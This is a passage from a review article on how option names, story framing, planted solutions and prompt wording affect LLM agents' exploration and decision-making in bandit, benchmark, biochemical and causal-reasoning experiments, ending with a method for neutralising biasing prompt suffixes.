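- names that draw on knowledge of the world, such as "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert", or a flannel shirt and a tank top in a cold climate (the plain bandit has no such version)

Helpful labels put the best-sounding name on the option that pays 75. Misleading labels swap the names of the best and worst options and keep the middle option's name the same.

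In the main results, each option always gives exactly its average reward. An agent that tries each option once and then stays with the best loses 0 + 25 + 50 = 75 out of a possible 500, for a regret of 0.15. UCB1 also scored 0.15. An agent that picks one option at random and never changes has an expected regret of 0.5. The table gives the regret for codes and for names based on world knowledge, with the average number of options tried in brackets.

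| Model and scenario | Codes | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, farm | 0.15 (3.0) | 0.10 (2.5) | 0.28 (2.9) |
| Qwen3-32B, clothing | 0.16 (3.0) | 0.04 (1.7) | 0.86 (1.4) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, farm | 0.47 (1.4) | 0.01 (1.1) | 0.97 (1.1) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, clothing | 0.47 (1.2) | 0.07 (1.2) | 0.91 (1.2) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, farm | 0.15 (3.0) | 0.15 (3.0) | 0.15 (3.0) |
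| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, clothing | 0.15 (3.0) | 0.07 (2.1) | 0.56 (2.2) |

Austin and colleagues conclude that meaningful labels reduce exploration. This is clearly true of Qwen on the clothing task, where it tried all three items when they had codes but fewer than two when they had names. OLMo, however, barely explored these two scenarios under any labels, and its regret of 0.47 with codes is about what we would expect from an agent that picks an option at random and keeps choosing it. Names could therefore do little to reduce OLMo's exploration, but they determined which option it got stuck on, and this moved its regret almost from one end of the scale to the other.

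Rank labels had an even stronger effect in several conditions. When they were misleading, Qwen's regret ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 across scenarios, and OLMo's ranged from 0.79 to 1.00. A regret of 1.00 means that OLMo recommended the worst item on all ten turns of every run. Adjectives affected Qwen less (its regret was about 0.3 when they were misleading), but on the clothing task they affected OLMo almost as strongly as ranks did.

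Gemini was the strongest of the three and matched UCB almost everywhere. Misleading adjectives had no measurable effect on it, and misleading ranks had only a small one. The exception was the clothing task with realistic names. Austin and colleagues suggest that the other tasks may have been too easy for Gemini, and that it may rely more on names as tasks get harder. When they raised the number of options in the plain bandit from three to five, its regret under misleading ranks rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three of the five on average. The increase is large, though some of it was inevitable because five options take longer to try.

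Gemini also had the advantage of unlimited reasoning, while Qwen and OLMo were limited to 150 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Any difference in their results could therefore come from the model or from the extra reasoning. Flash Lite is also one of Google's lighter models, so its results are weak evidence about the strongest models now in use.

Each condition had only ten runs, and Austin and colleagues say that firm statistical claims would need more. Differences of a few hundredths are too small to interpret with so few runs, but a jump from 0.16 to 0.86 is hard to explain by chance.

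### Is it a mistake to trust the label?

Austin and colleagues treat any influence of names as a departure from correct, reward-driven behaviour. That seems too strict, since a name can carry information, as on the farm. An agent with no results yet can reasonably start with "Highest Reward". The prompt doesn't give the range of possible rewards, so if that option returns 25, the agent can't tell whether 25 is good and still has no evidence against the name.

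The agent's mistake is not checking the other options. With nine turns left, trying another option risks one poor reward, but finding a better one would increase its reward on every later turn. Skipping the check makes sense only if the agent is very sure that the label is accurate.

Results with negative rewards fit this reading. When Austin and colleagues made the rewards −25, −50 and −75 on the clothing task with misleading ranks, Qwen's regret fell from 0.90 to 0.15 and OLMo's from 1.00 to 0.38. In a separate test, they forced the first choice to be the option with the favoured name and set its reward between −2 and 2. Qwen and OLMo were much more likely to try another option immediately if the reward was below zero. Agents apparently treat a negative number as a bad result even when they have nothing to compare it with. This can also make their choices worse. With helpful ranks on the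 same clothing task, negative rewards raised Qwen's regret from 0.01 to 0.14, because it looked for something better when it already had the best item.

### Warnings and instructions to explore

Austin and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. The first added a warning that action names may be misleading and don't necessarily correlate with reward. The second added the same warning plus "Make sure to explore". The table shows regret under misleading labels, with their totals converted to the 0–1 scale.

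| Model, scenario and label | Original prompt | Warning | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, farm, world knowledge | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| OLMo, clothing, ranks | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Qwen, clothing, ranks | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.19 |
| Qwen, clothing, world knowledge | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Qwen, farm, world knowledge | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Gemini, clothing, world knowledge | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

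The warning alone did little for OLMo and Qwen in most of these cases, and in one case regret was higher with the warning. It was enough to make Gemini try all three items in every run. The instruction to explore usually had a much larger effect on OLMo and Qwen, as one would expect, because it tells the agent what to do instead of leaving it to judge whether exploring is worthwhile.

Both changes usually raised regret when the labels were helpful. With the warning and instruction together, Qwen's regret on the farm with helpful ranks rose from 0.03 to 0.21. A developer who doesn't know whether an agent's labels are reliable therefore can't assume that the longer prompt is better, although in these figures it could lower regret much more than it could raise it.

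### What the bandit leaves open about the final decision

*Semantic Bandits* has no separate final decision, since the tenth pick counts for no more than the first. The option names differ between conditions from the first turn, so the experiment measures their total effect on exploration and choice. The exploration counts suggest that, under misleading names, OLMo usually had no evidence in favor of "Arid Desert" that it could have ignored.

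Misleading names seem to have hurt OLMo mainly by keeping it from trying the best field, "Arid Desert". On the farm with those names, OLMo lost an average of 335 of a possible 350 points in its last seven turns under the original prompt. With the warning and the instruction, it tried all three fields in every run and lost only 5. Once it had seen what the fields yielded, it chose Arid Desert nearly every time despite the name.

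The test doesn't cleanly separate exploration from choice, though. The same prompt warned OLMo about the labels, which could have changed how it chose as well as how much it explored, and Austin and colleagues did not try the instruction without the warning. The rewards also had no noise and the prompt displayed the averages, so the best field was about as easy to recognise as possible. Giving OLMo a fixed history covering all three fields would test its choices separately from its exploration.

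One run that Austin and colleagues print in detail shows how the effects can mix. Gemini had to recommend shirts to a user in a cold climate, under misleading names. The tank top had a reward of 75, but Gemini never tried it, calling it "objectively the worst choice" for the cold in its reasoning. It mostly recommended a midweight T-shirt, which had the highest reward it had seen, 50, compared with 25 for a flannel shirt. On the seventh turn, it went back to the flannel shirt because that suited the climate better in theory, then returned to the T-shirt.

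Most of those choices followed the results, and the names mattered mainly because they left those results incomplete. The return to the flannel shirt looks more like a name outweighing evidence, although the prompt had said that rewards were random draws, so returning to an item with two trials wasn't absurd.

### The story around the options

Names are only part of the wording an agent sees. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) keeps the possible actions the same and changes the story around them. The agent investigates a disease outbreak on an island, a fault in a company's computers or the theft of a diamond from a mansion. Every game has four stages, six locations and seven scenarios, and the agent can read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move. It can use each source only once per stage, so it has to be selective. Between stages, the game clears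 the agent's history and carries over only its last answer.

Wang and colleagues also gave each agent one of ten personas, such as "methodical and thorough" or a preference for learning through conversation. They ran three trials of every combination with each of three models (Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B), for a total of 1,890 sessions. They measured 16 features of behaviour, including the share of actions of each type, and used η² to compare how much of the variation came from the story and how much from the persona. η² is the sum of squares due to one factor divided by the total sum of squares.

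For reading, talking and testing, the story accounted for 5 to 31 times as much variation as the persona. All three models read most in the computer game, talked most in the disease game and tested most in the mansion. Persona mattered slightly more than the story only for Llama's movement between locations (0.25 against 0.21).

Wang and colleagues call these tendencies "narrative priors" and argue that they come from stereotypes in the training text, in which doctors consult people and detectives examine clues. As evidence that the agents weren't just adapting sensibly to each game, they report that agents that talked more in the disease game succeeded less often with two of the three models (a correlation of −0.29 for GPT-4o), as did agents that tested more in the mansion (−0.25 for GPT-OSS). In the computer game, however, agents that read more succeeded more often (about +0.34).

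These correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem. An agent that is already lost may start talking to everyone, so failure could cause the talking. The computer game also had fewer characters to talk to (five, against seven in the others), but this can hardly explain why talking made up 6% of actions there and 29% in the disease game. A larger worry is that the useful clues may be in different kinds of source in different games, in which case some of the difference in behaviour would be a response to what the agents found.

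Predicting the behaviour in advance is a better test. Wang and colleagues planned a fourth game, in which a kitchen inspector investigates a problem with a dish. Before building it, they predicted that agents would talk more than they did on average in the other three games, because text about cooking often involves people working together. GPT-4o talked in 21.3% of its actions, compared with an average of 17.7% in the other three. The difference is about half a standard deviation (d = 0.48) and is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

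The prediction succeeded, but it wasn't very demanding, because the computer game's 6.2% lowered the average considerably. Without that game, the average would have been 23.5% and the prediction would have failed. The kitchen game was below the disease game (28.6%) and only three points above the mansion game (18.3%).

Instructions changed behaviour here too, but the story still had an influence. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to devote at least 60% of its actions to one type, that type became more common in eight of nine cases. Its share still differed between games by 17 to 27 percentage points, compared with 13 to 33 without the instruction. An instruction to run more tests had no effect in the mansion.

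The wording of a persona also mattered. The sociable persona included the words "conversation" and "discussion", which are close in meaning to the action "talk". Wang and colleagues replaced them with phrases such as "dialogic sense-making", intending to keep the same personality. To test whether the persona shifted behaviour in the same direction in every game, they calculated the average correlation between its profiles after subtracting each game's average. The correlation fell from 0.22 with the original wording to 0.01 with the new wording. A description seems to affect an agent's actions more reliably when its words resemble the names of the available actions.

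Finally, they replaced the action verbs with codes, so that "read" became ACTION_ALPHA and "talk" became ACTION_BETA. If the verbs had caused the differences between games, the codes should have reduced them. In the disease game, talking instead rose from 31% to 52% of actions, and reading fell from 29% to 4%. Reading in the computer game stayed at about 59%, and the rise in testing in the mansion game could easily be due to chance. Each game had only seven sessions, so the sizes of these changes are very uncertain, but the results show no sign that the codes weakened the story's influence. Even if an experimenter replaces every option name with a code, the task description may still give the agent strong expectations about what to do.

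## Do agents act on what they find?

In the bandit experiments, agents that saw misleading names often never tried the best option, so they had no evidence in its favour to use or ignore. Testing whether agents use what they find requires cases in which the agent has certainly seen something useful. Engländer creates such cases by placing a task's complete solution where the agent is likely to find it.

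### Solutions left in plain view

The study, from April 2026, adds solutions to three existing benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks such as handling files and administering systems, and SWE-Bench Verified consists of real software bugs to repair. In both, the agent's working folder contains an extra file, solution.sh, that completes the task when the agent runs it. In AppWorld, agents use simulated apps to do everyday chores such as managing email and calendars, and the help text lists an extra command, described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

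The main comparison uses three models from 2025: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Z.AI's GLM-4.7, and Cohere's Command A Reasoning with further training on terminal tasks. Each model attempted every task ten times. In each run, the agent counts as having seen the solution if one of its commands revealed the solution file or command, and as having used it if any of its commands referred to it, even if only to open the file.

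| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

The most striking result is from AppWorld, where gpt-oss-120b saw the command in 97.5% of runs but called it in only 0.5%. Calling it would have helped a lot, since the model succeeded in only about 43% of runs.

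Both Terminal-Bench columns count all runs, including those in which the agent never saw the file, so the second column understates how often agents use a solution they have seen. Dividing the second column by the first gives the rate of use among runs in which the agent saw the file, which is 46% for gpt-oss-120b and about 63% for each of the other two models. On Terminal-Bench, then, Engländer's statement that agents ignore the solutions they discover in the majority of trials even under the best settings is true only of gpt-oss-120b. However, the prompt in these runs told the agent to investigate every file it discovered. When both that instruction and a general one to explore were removed, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 23% of runs instead of 37%.

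More reasoning also helped on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it saw at its low reasoning setting, 37% at medium and 46% at high. On AppWorld, it almost never used the solution at any setting.

Extra tools had the opposite effect. When Engländer gave agents on SWE-Bench a dedicated file editor in addition to the command line, they used the solution less often in all four comparisons. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate fell from 17% to 11% of runs in one agent program and from 16% to 8% in another. Agents with an editor may start editing straight away instead of looking around first. The paper claims that the settings that make agents most curious also produce the best performance. This holds for the prompts tested but fits poorly with the editor results, because the editor also raised success on the original tasks.

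Training closely matched to the task went with less use of the solution on one benchmark and more on another. On AppWorld, a model trained on varied terminal tasks used the solution at least once in ten attempts on 42% of tasks, compared with 27% for a model trained only on AppWorld. The AppWorld-trained model succeeded more often on a single attempt (44% against 35%), but it lost this lead when both models had ten attempts. On SWE-Bench, the model trained on software repair used the solution more often than the one trained on terminal tasks. None of three efforts to train agents to notice unexpected information raised the rate of use.

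### Did the agents distrust the solution?

A file that appears to solve the task could be a trap, so a cautious agent might leave it alone. To test this, Engländer took the runs where agents saw the solution but didn't use it, and had GLM-4.7 sort them by what the agent wrote in the three turns after each sighting. The categories were that the agent never mentioned the solution, mentioned it without following up, suspected a trap, preferred its own approach, or planned to use the solution but never did.

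GLM-4.7 found no run in which either model examined suspected a trap. On SWE-Bench, the agent never mentioned the solution in over 96% of these runs. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned it in 50% of them, mentioned it without following up in 45%, and said it preferred its own approach in 5%. So gpt-oss-120b often registered the file at least enough to name it.

This is good evidence against open suspicion, but an agent can have a reason that it doesn't write down. For example, training that discourages cheating might make a model ignore a ready-made answer without comment. More reasoning led to more use, which is some evidence against deliberate avoidance, since a suspicious agent would have had more time to decide against opening the file.

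Engländer also tested whether agents could use the solution at all. When the prompt told gpt-oss-120b to find and run the file, it used the file in 95% of runs and its success rate rose from 56% to 82%. The agent was therefore able to use the file, but the user's instruction also removed any reason to distrust the file. Another condition tests distrust better. Just after the agent first saw the file, it got a message asking it to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. Use rose from 37% to 53% even though the message didn't say the file was safe, so inattention explains at least part of the gap.

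### Why an ignored finding doesn't show reliance on a name

Suppose a farmer finds a notebook in the barn with last year's harvests for both plots, puts it back on the shelf and goes on planting trial crops. The farmer has ignored very useful evidence, but this doesn't suggest a preference for the plot called "Productive Grassland". The farmer may just be used to learning about plots by planting them.

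Much the same is true of the planted-solution agents. They kept reading files, running commands and responding to the results, and many solved the task that way. No option in the experiment had an attractive name that pointed towards a different answer. The correct answer was the same with and without the planted file, so an agent that ignored the file could still have based its work entirely on other evidence. To attribute the behaviour to a textual prior, an experimenter would have to change what the words suggest and see the behaviour change as a result.

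Engländer varied one piece of wording, the file's name, and it made almost no difference to how often agents used the file. On SWE-Bench, with the editor available, agents used a file called SOLUTION.sh in 8.4% of runs and one called SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md in 7.0%. On Terminal-Bench, they used solution.sh and README.md equally often. If anything, these agents paid too little attention to a helpful name.

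### Results that the agent asked for

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive their evidence much more directly. An agent has ten rounds of experiments to find the best combination of ingredients for a chemical reaction, or the best sequence for a protein. It can run between 30 and 100 experiments in total, and the results come from published datasets. Before each round, the prompt lists every experiment so far with its result.

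The study, dated 29 September 2026, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, all from 2026, and GLM-4.7 on seven datasets. There were three versions of the prompt:

- The default prompt names the task and the ingredients and describes their chemical properties.
- The alias prompt keeps the descriptions but, for most datasets, replaces the names with labels such as "ligand_1". (A ligand is a molecule that binds to a metal, here to tune a catalyst.)
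- The blind prompt removes the chemistry altogether and asks the agent to choose among unrelated words, such as "Lamborghini" and "birch".

The labels were shuffled between runs, so no word could consistently favour one ingredient.

Comparing the default and blind prompts shows how much the agent's chemical knowledge helped. The average advantage was about one round of experiments (95% interval −0.2 to 2.6), so the knowledge may not have helped at all. Akke and colleagues also compared the agents with Bayesian optimisation, a family of statistical methods that predict the result of each untried experiment, estimate the uncertainty of that prediction, and use both to choose the next experiment, for example with the UCB rule. Agents with the default prompt beat the best statistical method on two of the seven datasets, but no version of the agents clearly beat the average of the statistical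 methods across all seven.

An agent might do badly because it relies too heavily on its chemical knowledge or because it reads too much into each new result. The scores can't distinguish these causes, so Akke and colleagues estimated what the agents believed in two ways. They estimated the stated belief by having another model read the agent's reasoning and assign each ingredient a probability of belonging to the best combination. They inferred the action belief from how often the agent selected each ingredient.

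A rational agent cannot predict which way its own belief will move next. If it expected the next harvest to make it more confident in Grassland, it should already be more confident. In symbols, if b is the agent's probability for an option,

E[bₜ₊₁ | everything known at time t] = bₜ

An agent that clings to its prior violates this because its strong beliefs tend to get stronger. An agent that overreacts to results violates it in the opposite direction. Its strong beliefs tend to weaken because earlier results had pushed them too high.

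A second test compares how far an agent's beliefs move with how much uncertainty they remove. Movement is the sum of squared changes in the probabilities, uncertainty is 1 − Σp², and excess movement is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. If an agent's probability for Grassland goes from 50% to 80% after one harvest and back to 50% after the next, each step adds 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 of movement. The agent ends up exactly as uncertain as it began, so all 0.36 of its movement is excess. A rational agent will sometimes reverse like this, but its average excess over many runs is zero. Clinging to a prior makes the average negative, and overreaction makes it positive.

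Noise in the belief estimates also looks like overreaction, because an estimate can change when the belief hasn't. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and tested the correction on a simulated rational agent, which appeared to overreact before the correction but not after. Even with the correction, all five models overreacted under all three prompts. Their beliefs changed about three times as much after the first results as in later rounds. Akke and colleagues conclude that the models' priors didn't keep them from updating, and that most of the priors' influence was probably gone after one round.

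The action beliefs gave the same result, but they are a weaker check than they may seem, because an agent that tries one ingredient and then another to learn about both will appear to have changed its mind. The stated beliefs have a separate problem, shared by any use of rationales, because they depend on the agent's reasoning being an accurate record.

### Reacting strongly but searching close to home

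The agents overreacted to their results. They also kept choosing experiments very similar to ones they had already run, which Akke and colleagues call "context-stickiness". The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning, but how strongly a model said it wanted to explore was unrelated to how new its chosen combinations were. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty barely changed their exploration.

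Removing the list of past results had a larger effect. The agent could then learn from those results only through a tool that fitted a statistical model to them and recommended candidates, and it explored about as much as a standard statistical method. Some of that exploration surely came from the tool's recommendations. But agents that had the same tool and could also see the list explored less, so seeing the list seems to have kept them close to past experiments. Removing the list did not clearly improve overall performance. Some datasets reward local search, and an agent that stays close to its best results may do well on those.

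Studies disagree about whether models use experimental feedback at all. Karim and Keon describe a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues in which shuffling the results of genetic experiments left a model's performance essentially unchanged, and a 2026 study by Wainrib and colleagues in which shuffling removed the benefit of feedback. Akke and colleagues suggest that an agent may respond to feedback and still be unaffected by shuffling, because shuffling doesn't change which experiments are listed and the agent searches near those experiments. This is plausible and may explain the disagreement, but Akke and colleagues didn't run the shuffled experiment themselves.

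### An ingredient with an unfamiliar name

A name had a very large effect in at least one case that the averages don't show. The best ligand for one reaction is CgMe-PPh, which is obscure. Akke and colleagues found 13 Google Scholar hits for it, compared with 2,600 for X-Phos, a well-known alternative, when searched together with palladium. The figures below give the share of GPT-5.4's selections that used each ligand.

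| Ligand | Default prompt | Blind prompt |
|---|---|---|
| CgMe-PPh (the best) | 5.6% | 48.5% |
| X-Phos (the best known) | 63.3% | 12.3% |

With the alias prompt, which kept the chemical descriptions, GPT-5.4 chose CgMe-PPh 22% of the time. Both the name and the description therefore seem to have made GPT-5.4 less likely to choose it. In a fifth of its runs with the default prompt, GPT-5.4 never mentioned CgMe-PPh. In other runs, it sometimes called the ligand promising to explore but didn't try it. Qwen3.5 showed a similar but smaller effect, and the other three models showed no clear one.

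This is consistent with the finding that agents overreact to data. An agent can overreact only to results it has collected, and measuring how its beliefs change after each experiment provides little information about an ingredient it rarely tests.

When the models did receive data, the effect of a name seemed to fade. The name of one protein, TrpB, refers to the amino acid tryptophan. In the first round, the models chose tryptophan slightly more often when the prompt named the protein (6.5% of positions, against 4.8% without the name). Over all ten rounds, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Tryptophan was a poor choice for this protein, and the models partly learned that from their results.

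### How both results can hold

Agents in one study ignore a complete solution, while agents in another read too much into every result. GLM-4.7 was tested in both studies and behaved both ways, so the contrast is not just a difference between models.

The more likely explanation is how the information reached the agent. In the biochemical study, the results appear under their own heading, and the prompt includes an instruction to evaluate past rounds before choosing the next experiments. The planted solution appears as one line in a list of files or commands, usually while the agent is looking for something else. Engländer suggests that agents learn to overlook such information in training, because tools in the training examples nearly always return the kind of thing the agent was looking for, so agents get little practice at noticing anything else.

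Another of Engländer's conditions supports this. When the solution was written into the task prompt instead of left in a file, gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 76% of runs, compared with 45% when the solution was in neither place. Neither study ran a more direct test, which would give one agent the same experimental results once in the prompt and once in a file that it comes across while doing something else.

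Engländer measures whether an agent used a finding at all, while Akke and colleagues measure how strongly it reacted to findings it was obviously using. To perform well, an agent must use its findings, react to them to the right degree, and choose sensibly what to test next. That is why the biochemical agents could be free of their priors and still not beat a statistical method.

### Sixty noisy measurements

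Karim and Keon (October 2026) separate the loss due to poor exploration from the loss due to a poor final decision. Their simulated laboratory has 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters, and an agent can make 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four. About 15% of measurements fail and return nothing, and the rest have random error of about 7%. The laboratory rejects orders for the bottom 93% of candidates, which stand for proteins that don't work, and the agent must choose a replacement. At the end, the agent nominates one candidate and is scored on that candidate's true value.

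The agent's shortfall from the best possible score splits into two parts:

total loss = (best candidate available − best candidate measured) + (best candidate measured − candidate nominated)

The first bracket is the loss from exploration. The second is the loss from the final decision, which is large if the agent measured a good candidate and then nominated a worse one.

The next table shows the share of measurements that re-tested old candidates (repeats) and the true value of the final pick. It covers an artificial set of candidates and a real protein, GB1, whose amino acids have scrambled names. The best possible score is 8.76 on both. The last row shows a simple rule that tries one-letter changes to the best candidate so far.

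| Agent | Artificial: repeats | Artificial: final pick | GB1: repeats | GB1: final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Poor allocation did little harm on the artificial set. All five models finished within 0.25 of the simple rule, and even that gap overstates the rule's advantage, because Karim and Keon chose its number of repeats after seeing which number worked best. On GB1, poor allocation did far more harm to two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, which tested an average of only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates in a whole campaign.

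On the artificial set, the three models that repeated most did act on what they found. They chose almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, and nearly all of their loss came from poor exploration. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the simple rule but lost more at the final decision (0.38, against 0.23), because it often trusted a single lucky reading. Karim and Keon replayed its campaigns and spent the last round re-testing its leading candidates, but this recovered only about a quarter of that loss.

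The models apparently repeated old measurements because they had trouble thinking of new candidates that the laboratory would accept. The list of untried candidates reduced the repeats and raised the final picks of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 on GB1 by more than three points. Attractive names cannot explain any of this, because the candidates are arbitrary strings of letters. Neither losing track of the results nor worrying too much about noise seems to be the cause. A running summary of the readings changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points, and the three models still spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on repeats when the readings were exact.

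### Reading the evidence through a favoured rule

An agent can also gather evidence and pay attention to it, but misread it because it expects a certain kind of explanation. Psychologists study this in children with the blicket test. A machine lights up when objects called "blickets" are placed on it, and the child has to work out which objects are blickets. The machine may need only one blicket (an OR rule) or all of them together (an AND rule).

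*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned the test into a text game with four or eight objects, two of which are blickets. The agent has up to 32 steps to move objects on and off the machine, and then says which are blickets. With N objects and two possible rules, there are 2ᴺ⁺¹ hypotheses, or 512 for eight objects. The best experiments are those expected to eliminate the most hypotheses, and a program that always chose them solved the game under both rules.

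The agents, built on models from 2024 and early 2025 such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model, did worse under the AND rule, partly because they explored poorly. An agent that tests the objects one at a time under this rule never sees the light come on, so it learns little about which objects matter.

GX-Chen and colleagues then separated exploration from inference by showing every model the same records. One record, from the program, ruled out all but one hypothesis. Every model did better under the AND rule with this record than with one that GPT-4o had collected, so poor exploration had been part of the problem. But only the DeepSeek reasoning model came close to a perfect score, and GPT-4o still did worse under AND than under OR.

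The remaining errors under the AND rule are errors of inference, because the program's record eliminated every alternative. Favouring OR may be reasonable when the evidence is ambiguous, but here it was not. Names did not cause these errors, since "blicket" is an invented word and the objects have only numbers. The agent's expectation is about how machines work, so replacing labels with codes would not change it.

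GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias by having the model write out many different hypotheses as short programs, give them equal weight, and choose actions to eliminate as many as possible. With enough hypotheses, the agent did as well under AND as under OR.

Newer models do better, but not uniformly. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) ran a version with four objects and another invented word, "nexiom". To succeed, an agent had to identify both the objects and the rule.

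| | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Human adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |

GPT-5, from August 2025, did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues stress that models still lag behind the best human explorers on the AND rule, but they picked those people for their perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. The 24 trials are six arrangements, each repeated four times with randomness set to its minimum, so they contain less information than 24 separate problems would.

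Under the AND rule, 69% of adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of adults who watched a record of someone else's tests, even though both groups saw the same evidence. If models behave similarly, a fixed history could make an agent look worse at inference than it is when it collects its own evidence.

*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (April 2026) uses the game's plain AND and OR rules only as an easy baseline, and reports that all of its agents solved them in every run.

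A favoured explanation can also affect which evidence an agent looks for. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models three numbers that fit a hidden rule and let them propose further triples to test. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4 and 6, and the agent guesses "even numbers that go up by two". Testing 8, 10 and 12 will get a "yes" whether the rule is that guess or just "increasing numbers". Testing 1, 2 and 3 can tell the two rules apart. The models mostly proposed tests that fit their current guess, and those that did this less tended to find the rule more often.

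Prompts that encouraged the models to consider opposites or an alternative rule raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Those averages match the figures for models that reason before answering. Among models that answered directly, the prompt about opposites raised success from about 19% to 25%, but the prompt about an alternative rule lowered it to 13%. Jhaveri and colleagues also trained models on examples of the improved behaviour, and those models then did better on the blicket test, which was not part of their training.

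## What happens when the wording after the evidence is made neutral?

Rewording a prompt won't remove a general expectation such as the preference for OR rules, but it can remove influences that are in the prompt itself. For example, the request for a decision after the last harvest may contain a phrase that favours one plot. Such a phrase is a suffix, meaning text that comes after the history or the neutral part of an option's name and may favour an answer. An experimenter can replace it with text that favours neither plot and leave the harvests unchanged. "Suffix neutralisation" describes this procedure, which combines ordinary experimental controls, but it isn't an established term.

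### Replacing only the ending

Suppose the harvests strongly favour Desert and the final prompt reads "Choose one plot for good. Most farmers would hesitate to plant in a desert." To measure the effect of the last sentence, the experimenter would:

1. Record a run up to the moment of decision and keep that history fixed.
2. Mark every phrase after the history that might favour an answer, including phrases in the list of options. In "Plot B: arid desert", the neutral part is "Plot B" and the suffix is "arid desert".
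3. Write a replacement that favours neither plot and has about the same length, position and format, such as "Most farmers would keep a note of the choice."
4. Show the replacement to the agent without any harvests. If the agent leans towards one plot more than it does with no sentence at all, the replacement isn't neutral for that agent.
5. Rerun only the final decision, many times with each ending, and compare the differences with the variation between identical prompts.

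As long as the history and the list of options both use the neutral name "Plot B", the experimenter can change the suffix in the options without changing which harvests belong to which plot. If the history also contains the words "arid desert", those words can still influence the agent, and the test then measures only the additional effect of the suffix in the options.

Some text that favours an option should stay. "The desert floods every third year" is a fact about the plot, and "choose the plot that needs less water" sets the goal. Replacing either changes the evidence or the task, so even a grounded decision may change.

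Neutral replacement is one of several possible edits, and they answer different questions. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Edit | Last sentence of the prompt | Runs that pick Grassland |
|---|---|---|
| None | Most farmers would hesitate to plant in a desert. | 40% |
| Placebo rewording | Planting in a desert would make most farmers hesitate. | 38% |
| Deletion | (no sentence) | 35% |
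| Neutral replacement | Most farmers would keep a note of the choice. | 25% |
| Reversed wording | Most farmers would hesitate to plant in a grassland. | 10% |

A placebo rewording changes the words but keeps the meaning, including the preference for one plot. Here it moves the choice by 2 points, so the 15-point drop under neutral replacement is probably not just a reaction to new phrasing. Several placebos are better than one, since a single placebo may happen to have no effect.

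Deleting the sentence removes its content but also shortens the prompt. Replacing it with a neutral sentence keeps the length but adds new content, which may be why the two methods give different results in the table. Reversing the wording shows how much the sentence can change the agent's decisions in total, but not what the agent would decide without its influence.

### Deletion can hide a strong influence

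In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) compared deleting a plan with reversing it in customer-service and office tasks. The agent has two useful records to look up, such as two of a customer's orders, and can read either one first. It gets a plan that puts record A first, an otherwise identical plan that puts record B first, or no plan.

On 96 retail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna chose A in 90.9% of runs with the A plan, 84.9% with no plan and 0.3% with the B plan. The effect of reversing the plan is the sum of two differences:

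(A plan − B plan) = (A plan − no plan) + (no plan − B plan)

90.6 = 6.0 + 84.6

Deleting the A plan changed little because Luna usually read A first anyway. Anyone who tried only deletion might have concluded that Luna barely responds to plans, a risk Li and colleagues call the "default trap". On the farm, an agent that would pick Grassland by name anyway might also respond little when a sentence against deserts is deleted, but strongly when it is reversed.

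In a separate set of 20 retail tasks, Luna's default choice depended on the order in which the customer's records appeared. With no plan, Luna chose record A 96.7% of the time in the original order, but never chose the same record when the order was reversed. Removing the A plan therefore lowered the choice of A by 3 points in the original order and by 100 points in the reversed order. Switching between the two plans changed the choice by 100 points in both orders.

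These plans are instructions, so the agents were not wrong to follow them. The choices also concern which record to read next, not a final decision. When the agents continued to the end of their retail and airline tasks, their success rates with either plan were not clearly different from their success rates without a plan. A sentence can therefore determine an agent's next step almost completely without much visible effect on the final result.

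### Neutral text can change choices too

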